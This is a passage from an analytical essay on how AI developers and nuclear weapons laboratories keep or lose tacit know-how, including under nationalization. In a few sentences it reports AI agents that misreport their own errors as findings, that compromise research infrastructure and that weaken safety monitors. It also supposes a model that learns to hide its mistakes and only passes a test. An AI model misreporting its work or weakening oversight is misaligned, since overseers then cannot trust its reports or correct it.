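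But she found that the community was recruiting again. Stewardship funding had revived the laboratory, and new staff came to share their colleagues' belief that the country depended on them. In a training course for designers, veterans mixed the physics with stories about brilliant rescues and embarrassing failures. One young designer told her that the trade had accepted ways of doing things and said, "I'm learning the lore." McNamara concluded that commitment to the mission was the best protection against losing knowledge, though not enough by itself. She thought the laboratories were developing a new kind of expertise more than preserving the old one.

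McNamara's fieldwork is good evidence that people still wanted to learn the work and that veterans were teaching it, but it does not measure how well people learned it. She also points out that nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the American deterrent. This shows that others trusted the experts, but that trust could have lasted for some time after the skill had declined. She wrote from inside the weapons complex, which gave her access few outsiders get, though her employer had an interest in the answer.

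A senior designer told McNamara in an interview that doctors and lawyers have examinations, but nuclear tests had always shown which weapons designers were good. With testing over, he asked "who certifies the experts" and who would certify their replacements.

### What more than thirty years without a test can show

MacKenzie and Spinardi's uninvention argument predicts that skill will be lost if design work stops and no new generation learns it. The United States has not met those conditions. It stopped testing but kept paying people to model warheads, inspect them and replace their parts. Its experience therefore does not refute the argument, and the time since testing stopped is still shorter than the two generations MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind.

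Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, puts more weight on this continuing effort. He describes a nuclear weapons complex as a system that lasts only if people keep funding it, training recruits, modernizing the sites and keeping politicians interested. If that work slackens, the system starts to deteriorate and becomes harder to rebuild. He treats the irreversibility of disarmament as a matter of degree, ranging from a state that has dismantled its warheads but kept the parts and factories to one that has also given up the means of production. He thinks even the latter could probably rearm if it were determined to do so whatever it took. He calls his analysis speculative, since no established nuclear power has ever disarmed.

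According to Ritchie, the American laboratories kept their skills because the government never stopped supporting them. That fits what McNamara saw, but it leaves open whether today's designers are as skilled as those of 1992, when testing ended. A designer who started at 27 and completed ten years of training that year would be 71 in 2026. Nearly everyone who fully trained during the testing era has therefore reached retirement age, and their successors learned from them, from simulations and from old test results.

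An earlier pause gives some reason for concern. In 1958 the United States voluntarily stopped testing for three years. Veterans told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people at the laboratories came to trust their calculations more during those years, especially after some senior staff had left. "You start[ed] to believe your calculations," one said, and younger staff believed them even more. The laboratories had badly underestimated one effect of aging, and they discovered this only through an experiment after testing resumed. The error threw doubt on many of the weapons in service. Designers say they now understand that effect well, and their codes are far better. But better codes also produce more convincing pictures, which could lead people to trust them too much.

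In 1993, at a meeting of 22 current and retired leaders of Los Alamos, one participant predicted that there would be no shortage of people willing to certify untested weapons, especially their own designs. If he was right, a certificate is weak evidence of the signers' skill. Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the designers' judgment is still sound, and that sound designers would certify the warheads 95 percent of the time. A certificate raises the outsider's estimate to only about 83 percent if designers with poor judgment would certify the warheads 80 percent of the time, but to 95 percent if they would do so only 20 percent of the time. Thirty annual certificates also provide less evidence than thirty independent judgments would, because largely the same people issue them each year with the same codes.

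The laboratories have tried to make their confidence easier to examine. With statisticians' help, designers now estimate how far a warhead is from failing and how uncertain that estimate is. This method exposes gaps that people know about, but it cannot include an effect that nobody has thought of, like the impurity in Fogbank or the aging effect that the laboratories underestimated before 1961.

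Nuclear tests were too expensive to repeat often enough for useful statistics, and a successful test did not show that the designers understood why the weapon worked. But tests did sometimes produce unwelcome surprises, as some other checks still can. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of a warhead's non-nuclear parts, can test many of those parts separately, so a decline in their skill should show up as failures. The nuclear parts have to work together, so a decline in the judgment behind them could stay hidden much longer.

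Old test results can partly substitute for new tests. Before designers use a new code, they check that it reproduces earlier tests, although they may also have adjusted it to fit some of them. A stricter exercise would be to have a young designer predict the result of an old test before seeing it. Even then, someone has to know how to interpret the measurements. McNamara watched a retired scientist annotate data from a 1980s test. "This is all in my head," he told her. He was adding the notes because many things could have affected the data's quality, and a reader without test experience might not know to allow for them.

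## What a frontier AI developer knows and where that knowledge sits

Frontier AI developers, the few companies that build the most capable models, keep far more of their work in copyable form than weapons designers did. Their product is a file, and their staff work on computers that can record every command. But these companies also have people like the retired Los Alamos scientist who was still needed to annotate old test data, and outsiders can't easily tell which parts of the work depend on such people.

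### The layers of know-how

To make a model, staff collect and filter text and other data, then run a program that adjusts the model's weights until the model predicts the data well. This stage, called pretraining, runs on thousands of chips for weeks or months. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for good results. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), this second stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful and honest.

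| Layer | Explicit or tacit | Who or what holds it | How a developer could lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Explicit, but mostly unreadable | Files | Deletion; loss of the software that runs them |
| Code | Explicit; the reasons for it often tacit | Repositories and engineers | Changes in other software; departures |
| Data and its preparation | Explicit, except for judgments of quality | Stored files, filtering programs, data staff | Deletion, expired licences, sources that disappear |
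| Training settings | Explicit values, partly tacit reasons | Configuration files and the people who chose them | Departures |
| Failed experiments | Partly explicit | Logs and memories | Nobody writes them up; staff delete old logs |
| Running large clusters | Partly tacit, increasingly built into software | Operations staff and their tools | Lack of practice; new hardware |
| Choice of experiments | Mostly tacit | Researchers and teams | Departures; lack of practice |
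| Reasons for a model's behaviour | Partly explicit | Policy documents, incident reports, the people who trained it | Departures; restricted access to the reports |

A model's weights do not contain its training data or the recipe used to train it. A company that had only the weights could keep running the model and even train it further, but could not make a new one from scratch. Its engineers also could not learn much by inspecting the weights, whereas Lockheed's engineers could learn a lot by looking over an existing U-2.

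Configuration files don't show how exact a setting has to be. They record the learning rate, for example, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, but not whether a slightly higher rate would have ruined the run. Collins's laser builders had the same problem with their electrodes, since they knew the dimensions but not the tolerances.

A log of a failed experiment may not show whether the idea was bad or somebody tested it badly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from the research group Epoch AI, which had AI models attempt its staff's work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models under test. A developer that filed such a conclusion would have an explicit record that was wrong.

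Meta's published accounts of two training runs show know-how moving from people into software. *OPT* (2022), by Susan Zhang and colleagues, reports at least 35 manual restarts over about two months on 992 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days on up to 16,000 chips. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, because software handled the rest. The two papers count interventions slightly differently, but the change resembles the replacement of the "golden hands" of early DNA copying by machines.

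AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) have taken over less of the work of choosing what to try. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorted the company's use of agents by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. People still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

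AI researchers can learn this kind of judgment more easily than weapons designers, because they can run a small experiment and see within days whether they were right. A new team could probably rebuild much of it that way. But a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and full-size training runs are too expensive to repeat often. Judgment about what will work at full size should therefore take longer to replace.

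Knowledge of why a model behaves as it does may be the easiest to lose unnoticed. A developer can publish its general principles without recording why somebody added a certain set of training examples or restricted a certain tool. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, so it shut down a service used for training and later restored it with significant new restrictions. An engineer who joins in a few years without knowing about the incident may see those restrictions only as an inconvenience and remove them while they still matter. The opposite happened on the B61 bomb, where engineers kept working to a requirement that the military no longer needed.

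### Evidence that the knowledge is portable

A model's weights can be copied exactly, but a rival can also acquire some of the model's ability without them. In *distillation*, developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compared two ways of improving the same mid-sized model's score on a mathematics competition. Large-scale reinforcement learning raised the score to 47 percent, while training on answers from DeepSeek's much stronger model raised it to 73 percent. But distillation requires a stronger model to copy from, and a company that distils a rival's model doesn't learn how the rival made it.

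Competing AI developers stay close in capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that, on cybersecurity, the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) matched the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. On Epoch's general index of capabilities, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place and Google's was close behind. So if one of these companies lost the knowledge of how to train a frontier model, others would still have it. But the short gaps don't show how the followers caught up. They could have read papers, hired people, distilled models or worked things out for themselves, and only some of these involve explicit knowledge.

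Researchers at the leading AI companies generally told Harris and Harris (2025) that some single insights could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. *America's Superintelligence Project*, their report for the consultancy Gladstone AI, is based on more than 100 interviews. It cites DeepSeek-V3 as support, which combined three conceptually simple techniques and, by their account, used computing power more than ten times as efficiently as a result.

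A short conversation can save a team months of work. Suppose a team has 20 plausible ideas, of which one works, and each takes a month to test. If the team tests them in random order, it will need 10.5 months on average to find the right one. If somebody tells the team which one works, it needs one month. A list of the 19 failures would save just as much time, which is why records of failed experiments are valuable to a rival.

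The conversation does not save the last month, though, or supply the people who can run the test. Harris and Harris specify a conversation between experts, who already share years of practice. DeepSeek's engineers also had to make their techniques work on a real cluster, however simple the concepts were. Collins's laser builders knew that the TEA laser worked, and roughly how, but still needed help. The interviews are therefore good evidence that secrets leak easily from one frontier developer to another, but much weaker evidence that a developer could lose its experienced staff and carry on from notes. Harris and Harris also argue for tighter security, which gave them a reason to stress how easily secrets escape.

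The companies act as if they have explicit secrets worth protecting. When the independent evaluator METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that at least part of Anthropic's lead lies in knowledge that can be written down, not only in its researchers' heads.

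Some guarded records contain little know-how. Kaplan notes that AI companies rarely share figures for pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI published its loss trend in November 2026, and Anthropic did the same in December. A rival can learn from such a curve how good the models became, but not how to achieve the same results.

### What departures have shown

Companies compete hard for individual researchers, which they would not do if everything important were in files. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Offers that large suggest that Meta wanted something it could not get from public sources. They don't show that the knowledge was tacit, because a new employee may also remember a rival's unpublished results, and hiring someone also deprives a competitor of that person's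 work.

Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, argues that noncompete clauses, which bar people from joining a rival, restrict the flow of tacit knowledge in the United States. California, where several leading AI companies are based, does not enforce most of them. Tacit knowledge can therefore move quite easily between AI companies when employees change jobs.

The clearest case is the group behind Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Business Insider reported in May 2025 that 11 of the 14 researchers credited on the first Llama paper, published in 2023, had left the company. Two of them had cofounded the French company Mistral in spring 2023. By September of that year, Mistral had released a small model that beat a Llama 2 model almost twice its size on the tests in Mistral's paper. The founders had evidently taken their know-how with them, although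 the Llama papers had also made much of the method public.

Meta's loss is less clear. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Meta postponed its largest version. The departures may not be the reason, since most of the 11 had left in 2023, before Meta released the well-received Llama 3 models in 2024. A different and much larger group had taken over the work by then. Llama 4 was also the first Llama to use a mixture-of-experts architecture, and Meta was under pressure from DeepSeek's recent success. Any of these could have produced a weak model even if all 14 authors had stayed.

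Other departures are just as hard to interpret:

- **Character.AI** makes chatbots. Google hired its two founders and part of its research team in August 2024, and the company then stopped training large models of its own. Its interim chief executive gave the cost of training as the reason.
- **OpenAI** lost its chief technology officer and its chief research officer on the same day in September 2024, and by then only three of its 11 founders remained. It still had a share of first place on Epoch's index two years later.
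- **xAI** had lost half of its 12 founders by February 2026, some of them within weeks of each other. SpaceX was absorbing the company at the same time, so any later trouble could have come from the merger.

None of these companies lost a capability as Y-12 did when it forgot how to make Fogbank. They kept operating, had money to hire replacements and could recruit from rivals that did the same work. The cases suggest that a large developer can survive the loss of well-known people as long as many others hold the same knowledge. They don't show what would happen if most of a team left at once and the company could not hire from outside.

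### Research done by AI agents

All of these layers depend on people having done the work, which is less and less true. OpenAI published a second report in November 2026, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that estimates how often agents complete research tasks without human help.

| Tasks that researchers gave to agents | Period | Completed unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March 2026 | 23% |
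| Two to four hours of human work | October 2026 | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March 2026 | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18, 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | August 1 to October 18, 2026 | 25% |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents, so the rise does not measure ability alone. Researchers who learn which tasks agents do well will assign them more of those tasks.

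*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) describes the report's interviews with researchers. They criticized the agents' research judgment and credited people with the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent helped produce key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. The choice of experiments, the most tacit of the layers, may therefore be starting to shift to agents as well.

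Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share was 26 percent in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude supplied some of the ratings used to calculate this figure.

Epoch's tests set a higher standard, because its staff grade the models' work as they would a colleague's. In the October round, Hong and colleagues scored the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, at 65 percent of what they expect of an employee. They found the models better at well-defined tasks such as coding than at tasks needing judgment. They also dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could by then usually do it in one try. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real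 work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard, including the two that led Epoch's capabilities index.

### Agents as holders of knowledge

Agents keep knowledge differently from people. Their general skill is in the model's weights, where it does not fade, but what an agent works out during a task usually isn't stored there. Unless someone trains the model on it, only what the agent saved in notes or code carries over to the next session. An engineer who fixes a fault on Monday remembers some of it on Friday even if he wrote nothing down, but an agent that saved nothing may remember nothing.

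The earlier arithmetic also assumed that holders leave independently, but a thousand agents that run on the same weights all become unavailable if the company withdraws that model. Something like this happened at OpenAI in August 2026, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The company confined Astra to more secure research environments, and within a week the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Research continued because most of that capacity went to other models, but a team that relied on a single model for its know-how would have been disrupted more.

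Meanwhile, the number of human holders may shrink. OpenAI asked 101 people a hypothetical question about what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. In the earlier example with 20 compartments, a 40 percent cut, from five holders per compartment to three, raised the chance of losing every holder in at least one compartment from 5 to 42 percent. Whether agents can make up for the missing people depends on how well they do the work without them.

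The people who stay may also get less practice. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. OpenAI reported in September that attendance had fallen, that one team had stopped holding them, and that fewer people were posting in a main channel for technical help. Colleagues said that agents were very good at this troubleshooting. Using agents saves time, but office hours also let newcomers watch someone diagnose a fault and kept the experts in practice. In the forgetting model, the experts' q(t) falls towards zero. OpenAI did not measure whether anyone's skill had declined, and a decline may not matter if the agents stay available.

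### Code and results that nobody understood

Insiders at one leading company told Harris and Harris that AI had written as much as half of its code by February 2025, and that they expected the share to reach three-quarters by the end of that year. People review some of this code closely and some of it hardly at all. An organization may therefore depend on a program that no employee has ever understood. This can cause the same trouble as organizational forgetting, although nobody had the knowledge to begin with.

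An AI developer could lose something it didn't know it depended on, as happened with the unnoticed impurity in Fogbank. Suppose an agent writes a program to prepare training data, and a quirk in the program happens to remove duplicate documents. A year later, another agent tidies the program and unknowingly removes the quirk. The next model is slightly worse, and nobody connects this to the change.

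A software developer has better means of recovery than Y-12 had. If it has kept every version of the program and the original data, it can rerun an old version, compare the outputs and find the change that caused the problem. Y-12 could not bring back the starting material it used in the 1980s. But the developer first has to notice the problem, and a slightly worse model is harder to spot than an unusable batch. Retraining a large model to test each suspected change would also be very expensive.

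The changes can affect safety as well as performance. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A reviewer who doesn't know what a safeguard is for will have trouble recognizing a change that defeats it.

Research results raise a similar problem. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions that a computer can check. A formal check establishes that a proof is correct even if no person follows the argument. Without one, a mistake can spread: The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Most findings in AI research are claims that some change improves a model, which a proof checker can't confirm.

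One counterargument is that agents will relearn whatever people forget. An agent can read an entire codebase faster than a new engineer can find the right file. It can also explain what each part does and run hundreds of experiments to recover a lost setting. OpenAI's experience supports this argument, since its agents already solve troubleshooting problems that used to require a colleague who remembered the system.

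Old know-how may also matter less when methods change quickly. The Rundown AI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, a technique for training last year's model may already be obsolete by the time people forget it.

The argument is strongest for code, settings and cluster operation, where the records are full and a test soon shows whether a repair worked. It is weaker where success is hard to recognize. Epoch's agent, for example, mistook its own error for a discovery. OpenAI's success rates also do not show what agents could do alone, because the researchers who understood the systems were still there to choose the tasks. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

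Relearning also requires the agents to be running. If the lost knowledge is about the cluster they run on, the developer needs either a second cluster elsewhere or people who can restart the first.

Experiments can't replace a missing record of why developers trained a model as they did. An agent could test what happens when a developer removes a restriction and suggest several sensible purposes for it, but it could not learn from the code which purpose the people who added the restriction had in mind, or what they had seen go wrong.

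## How nationalization or strict compartments could lose AI know-how

AI agents can help a developer recover what its people forget, as long as the developer still has the agents, the machines and enough staff who know what to ask. A government that took over AI development, or divided it into strict compartments, could disrupt all three within weeks. Nobody has tried either with a frontier developer, so most of the evidence comes from written proposals, calculations and older secret programs.

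### The proposals

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that at least matches people at every kind of mental work. The commission, which advises Congress on China, wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and a high defence priority rating for the goods they need, according to details quoted in Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *questions unasked and unanswered*. Private companies would therefore have done much of the work, despite the program's name.

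Harris and Harris proposed a fuller design in their Gladstone AI report. They concluded that the Department of Energy should probably oversee a national project, because it has expertise in supercomputers, infrastructure and security. But most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that officials could manage the daily work well. They therefore proposed a public-private partnership in which AI companies would supply technical expertise, investors could earn returns from models that were safe to sell, and the government would pay for security and oversight. The project would need a new data center, preferably far from any city.

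In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the public should own half of the large AI companies. President Trump planned to discuss government stakes with their chief executives, and Masnick (2026), writing in Techdirt in July, cited reports that OpenAI was discussing a stake of 5 percent. In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman went further. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replied that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act, which gives it powers over private industry for national defence.

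Adam Thierer had argued the opposite in June, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejected both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" versions in which the government takes shares or profits. He sees markets as a discovery process in which competing firms find out which ideas work. Officials who owned AI systems would have to decide which firms and technical solutions deserved support.

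These proposals would have very different effects on know-how. A government that bought 5 percent of OpenAI would not need to vet or relocate anyone. The risk of losing know-how comes mainly from secrecy, relocation and mergers, which can happen with or without public ownership.

### Where things stood in December 2026

By early December the United States had not nationalized any leading AI company, but its intelligence agencies had become more involved. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) also examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) compared this to a secret regulatory regime and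 reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models.

The NSA's reported request about cryptography came closest to creating a compartment. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relayed a New York Times story that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt this research and confine any further work to a small, dedicated team that coordinated closely with the NSA. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

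The two companies replied on December 5 in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. While testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. But they announced no pause, and agreed with the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

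There is a good case for restricting access to these findings. A mathematical weakness is explicit knowledge that a thief could copy, and it would be hard to lose permanently, since two companies found such weaknesses separately within months. But testing models for dangerous cryptographic ability is a skill that every developer needs before each release, and if one small team did all of this work, few other people would stay in practice. The companies called this kind of testing best practice in cryptography, where "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

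### Staff who cannot get a clearance

If the government took over AI development under state-grade secrecy, it would first have to decide who may keep working. Harris and Harris quote a senior researcher at a leading American AI company who put the foreign-born share of researchers at "well over 50%" and added that a fairly high proportion of employees were Chinese nationals. This is one person's estimate, and many foreign-born researchers may be American citizens, so it does not show how many would fail a background check. But the United States normally gives clearances only to its citizens. Noncitizens need an exception called a Limited Access Authorization, which Harris and Harris want the government to expand aggressively.

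Checking citizenship would not be enough to screen every employee. Harris and Harris describe how Chinese officials have pressured people, including some US citizens, through relatives in China. They want investigators to ask where employees have travelled and where their families live, and they say real security could extend to reviewing personal phones and laptops. They accept that the project would have to give up technical depth for security.

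A rule against foreign-born scientists would have kept the spy Klaus Fuchs out of the Manhattan Project, but also Leo Szilard, Emilio Segrè and Edward Teller. An AI project that excluded everyone with relatives in a rival country would similarly lose many people who would never have leaked anything.

Even staff who eventually get a clearance may be unavailable when the project needs them most. Several security professionals told Harris and Harris that the Top Secret clearance process is too slow and overlooks useful information. A researcher waiting for clearance cannot do the secret work or teach it to anyone, and may take another job in the meantime. Harris and Harris suggest private background checks, which they say good providers can do better and much faster. The government would have to accept the results as grounds for giving access to its secrets.

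### Staff who refuse to stay

Cleared staff could still decline to work for the project. Harris and Harris found that most AI companies have a deep cultural aversion to anything beyond token security measures. Staff who had worked in an open office in San Francisco might not want to hand over their phones each morning at an isolated site. Others might object to military work. Some already leave over principle. Ackerman mentions Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". It is hard to predict what such people would do after a takeover, since some might trust a government more than a company.

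The terms of the takeover would also affect whether employees stayed. Many employees of AI companies own shares, so Ackerman's plan to pay the owners nothing would take money from the people whose skills the government needs. A contractor that kept its pay scale, as in Harris and Harris's partnership, would give them a better reason to stay.

In the Astute submarine program, Britain's Ministry of Defence wrongly assumed that its experienced officials would follow the work into industry. AI researchers have more choices than those officials had, because companies around the world want to hire them.

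China has reportedly used compulsion. Harris and Harris cite reports that the AI company DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports and that local governments told headhunters to stop approaching its staff. This may keep people with know-how in the country, but it can't make them teach well or volunteer what they know. An American government would also find such measures much harder to justify in peacetime.

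People who refuse to join a nationalized project could take their know-how to a rival, as two of Meta's Llama researchers did when they helped found Mistral. A takeover meant to keep American methods secret could therefore spread them if it drove enough people to foreign companies. When something breaks, an ordinary company can call a former engineer, but a secured project could not describe the fault to anyone who lacked a clearance.

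### Safety and capability teams in separate compartments

Need-to-know rules could also separate the people who stay from each other. Capability teams make models more powerful, while safety teams test whether models behave well and try to correct those that don't. An official might reasonably put the two teams in separate compartments, because safety tests expose a model's weaknesses and training methods are valuable to rivals.

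Suppose a safety team finds that a new model hides its mistakes from users. The cause is a recent change in how the training team scores the model's answers, but the safety team isn't allowed to see the scoring rules, and the training team isn't allowed to see the test. The safety team reports the problem, and the training team tries one change after another until the model passes. Nobody knows why the model hid its mistakes, and it may have learned only to pass that test.

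Strict compartments could quickly cut engineers off from existing knowledge. In an ordinary company, it might take years of staff turnover before engineers no longer knew the reason for a restriction like those OpenAI added after its July 2026 incident. If the incident report belonged to another compartment, an engineer might not know the reason on the first day of the new rules.

Separation makes safety staff freer to object to a model's release, because they don't report to the people building it. But a project can give them their own managers and still let them read the training records. Harris and Harris, who favour very tight security, also want the people in charge of balancing security, control and progress to have "clear visibility into all the relevant factors". They had heard repeatedly that some companies filter what they tell the government, so they want officials to have direct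 channels to technical staff. A state project that opened such channels could improve the flow of knowledge to officials while restricting it elsewhere.

### One project in place of several

A single national project would remove the reserve of know-how that several competing companies provide. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) focuses mainly on the risk of concentrated power, but several of its points also apply to know-how. With fewer rivals, fewer outsiders have both the expertise and the motive to expose faults. Competitors examine each other's systems and may publish safety research to look responsible, while a monopoly has less reason to do either.

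The cryptography findings are a small example of the benefit of duplication. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so either could have warned the government if the other had missed them or kept quiet. In a merged project with one small team, the discovery would have depended on what that team chose to test.

Staff of a national project could still read what foreign companies and universities published, as American developers read DeepSeek's papers. But papers seldom contain everything needed to repeat the work, as the laser builders Collins studied found. If the project were secret, its staff could ask outsiders few useful questions without revealing what they were working on.

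Merging companies can also cause forgetting even when nobody leaves. Each developer has its own code, data tools and ways of organizing a training run. A merged project would probably choose one system and retire the rest, and engineers from the other companies would become beginners again in part of their work. Lockheed's experience carried over only partly even between two versions of the same airliner. Engineers would also lose practice with the retired systems, including any whose advantages the project later needed.

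Having several competing projects also reduces the risk from bad management at any one of them. If management quality were entirely a matter of chance, the best of four projects would rank, on average, above 80 percent of all possible projects, while a single project would rank above only half. A national project might make up for this with more computing power. Forethought expects a gain from pooling chips but also expects more bureaucracy and less innovation, and it does not claim to know which effect would be larger.

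### A takeover in numbers

Moderate staff losses could add up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer depends on 50 critical skills, each held by three people. The government takes the developer over, 70 percent of staff can get a clearance, and 70 percent of those agree to stay. Each holder then has a 49 percent chance of staying (0.7 × 0.7) and a 51 percent chance of being lost.

If each holder is lost independently of the others, the chance of losing all three holders of a skill is 0.51³, or about 13 percent, by the same formula as for holders in compartments. About 7 out of 50 skills would lose all three holders. The chance that every skill would keep at least one holder is less than 0.1 percent.

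Departures that happen together make this much worse. Colleagues talk to each other, and a respected team leader who resigns may take the whole team with them. Suppose investigators still judge each person separately, but the holders of a skill decide as a group whether to stay. The risk for each person is still 0.51, but the chance of losing everyone with a given skill rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3³, or about 32 percent. The first term is the chance that the group refuses, and the second is the chance that it agrees but none of the three can get a clearance. About 16 skills would lose every holder.

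| Holders per skill | Skills lost if people decide separately | Skills lost if each group decides together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 13.0 | 18.2 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 15.9 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 15.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 15.0 |

*Expected number of skills, out of 50, that lose every holder. Illustrative figures.*

Increasing the number of people who hold a piece of know-how from three to five prevents most of the loss if each person decides separately whether to leave. The increase hardly helps if they decide in groups, because 30 percent of the groups leave whatever their size.

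Clearance denials may also be concentrated in particular teams. Harris and Harris note that AI researchers recommend and hire people through their social networks. If a team grew out of one foreign university's graduates, the same citizenship rule could disqualify all of them.

The takeover's popularity among staff could matter too. Suppose 90 percent of cleared staff would stay if it were popular and only 50 percent if it were unpopular, and both are equally likely. Average retention would still be 70 percent, but the developer would lose between two and three skills in the first case and about 14 in the second, assuming that people otherwise decide independently. A planner who prepared for average retention would have too few replacements if the takeover were unpopular.

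If the government could clear 90 percent of staff instead of 70 percent, and people decided separately whether to stay, the expected loss would fall from about seven skills to between two and three. Raising the share who agree to stay from 70 to 90 percent would have the same effect. Faster vetting and better terms for employees are therefore equally useful in this example, though their costs probably differ.

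The two 70 percent figures are guesses, and nobody has published a count of critical skills at an AI company. If good code and logs survive, an agent or a capable newcomer might recover a skill that no one still holds within days. The calculation fits best where the knowledge is mostly tacit, such as judging which small experiments will still work at full size. It also leaves out the time that remaining staff must spend training replacements.

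### Fast-changing methods, theft and pooled knowledge

One reply is that AI methods change too quickly for lost know-how to matter much. A warhead may stay in service for decades, so its makers have to preserve old skills. An AI developer may replace its training methods within months. If most of today's know-how will soon be obsolete, a project that lost some of it would need to catch up only once.

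This is a fair objection to treating AI like Fogbank, but it also makes the transfer the dangerous period. A takeover that stopped progress for half a year could erase most of the top closed models' cybersecurity lead over open-weight ones, even if the project later recovered every skill. Harris and Harris expect officials to abruptly recognize the need for a national project, which would leave little time for a careful handover. Some knowledge also ages slowly, including the reasons for old safety restrictions.

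A second reply is that theft could do more harm than forgetting. Harris and Harris give a hypothetical case in which training a model costs $10 billion with public methods but only $1 billion for a rival with stolen ones. They think Americans should assume that the Chinese government already knows every American AI company's algorithmic secrets. Their evidence comes largely from interviews with unnamed insiders and former officials, so outsiders can't easily check it. If they are right, tight security would protect only future discoveries. A botched nationalization would then be especially damaging, because the United States could lose methods that China had already copied.

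Whether secrecy is worth a delay depends on how much it reduces theft. Suppose a country has a 12-month lead, and a theft would erase it. If the chance of theft is 50 percent, the expected lead is six months. A government takeover that delays work by three months leaves a nine-month lead if no theft occurs, so it has to reduce the chance of theft to 33 percent to break even. If it delays work by six months, it has to prevent theft entirely to break even. These figures leave out sabotage, which Harris and Harris also fear, and the abuse of power that worries Forethought.

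It isn't clear that a single project would reduce theft much. Forethought thinks its weights would be harder to steal, because it would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on them. But it would also be a more attractive target, so it might provoke more serious attacks, and provoke them earlier. If it grew large enough, it could have more people and buildings to protect than several smaller projects. The government could instead require strong security at several companies without merging them, which might prevent much of the theft while keeping their separate knowledge.

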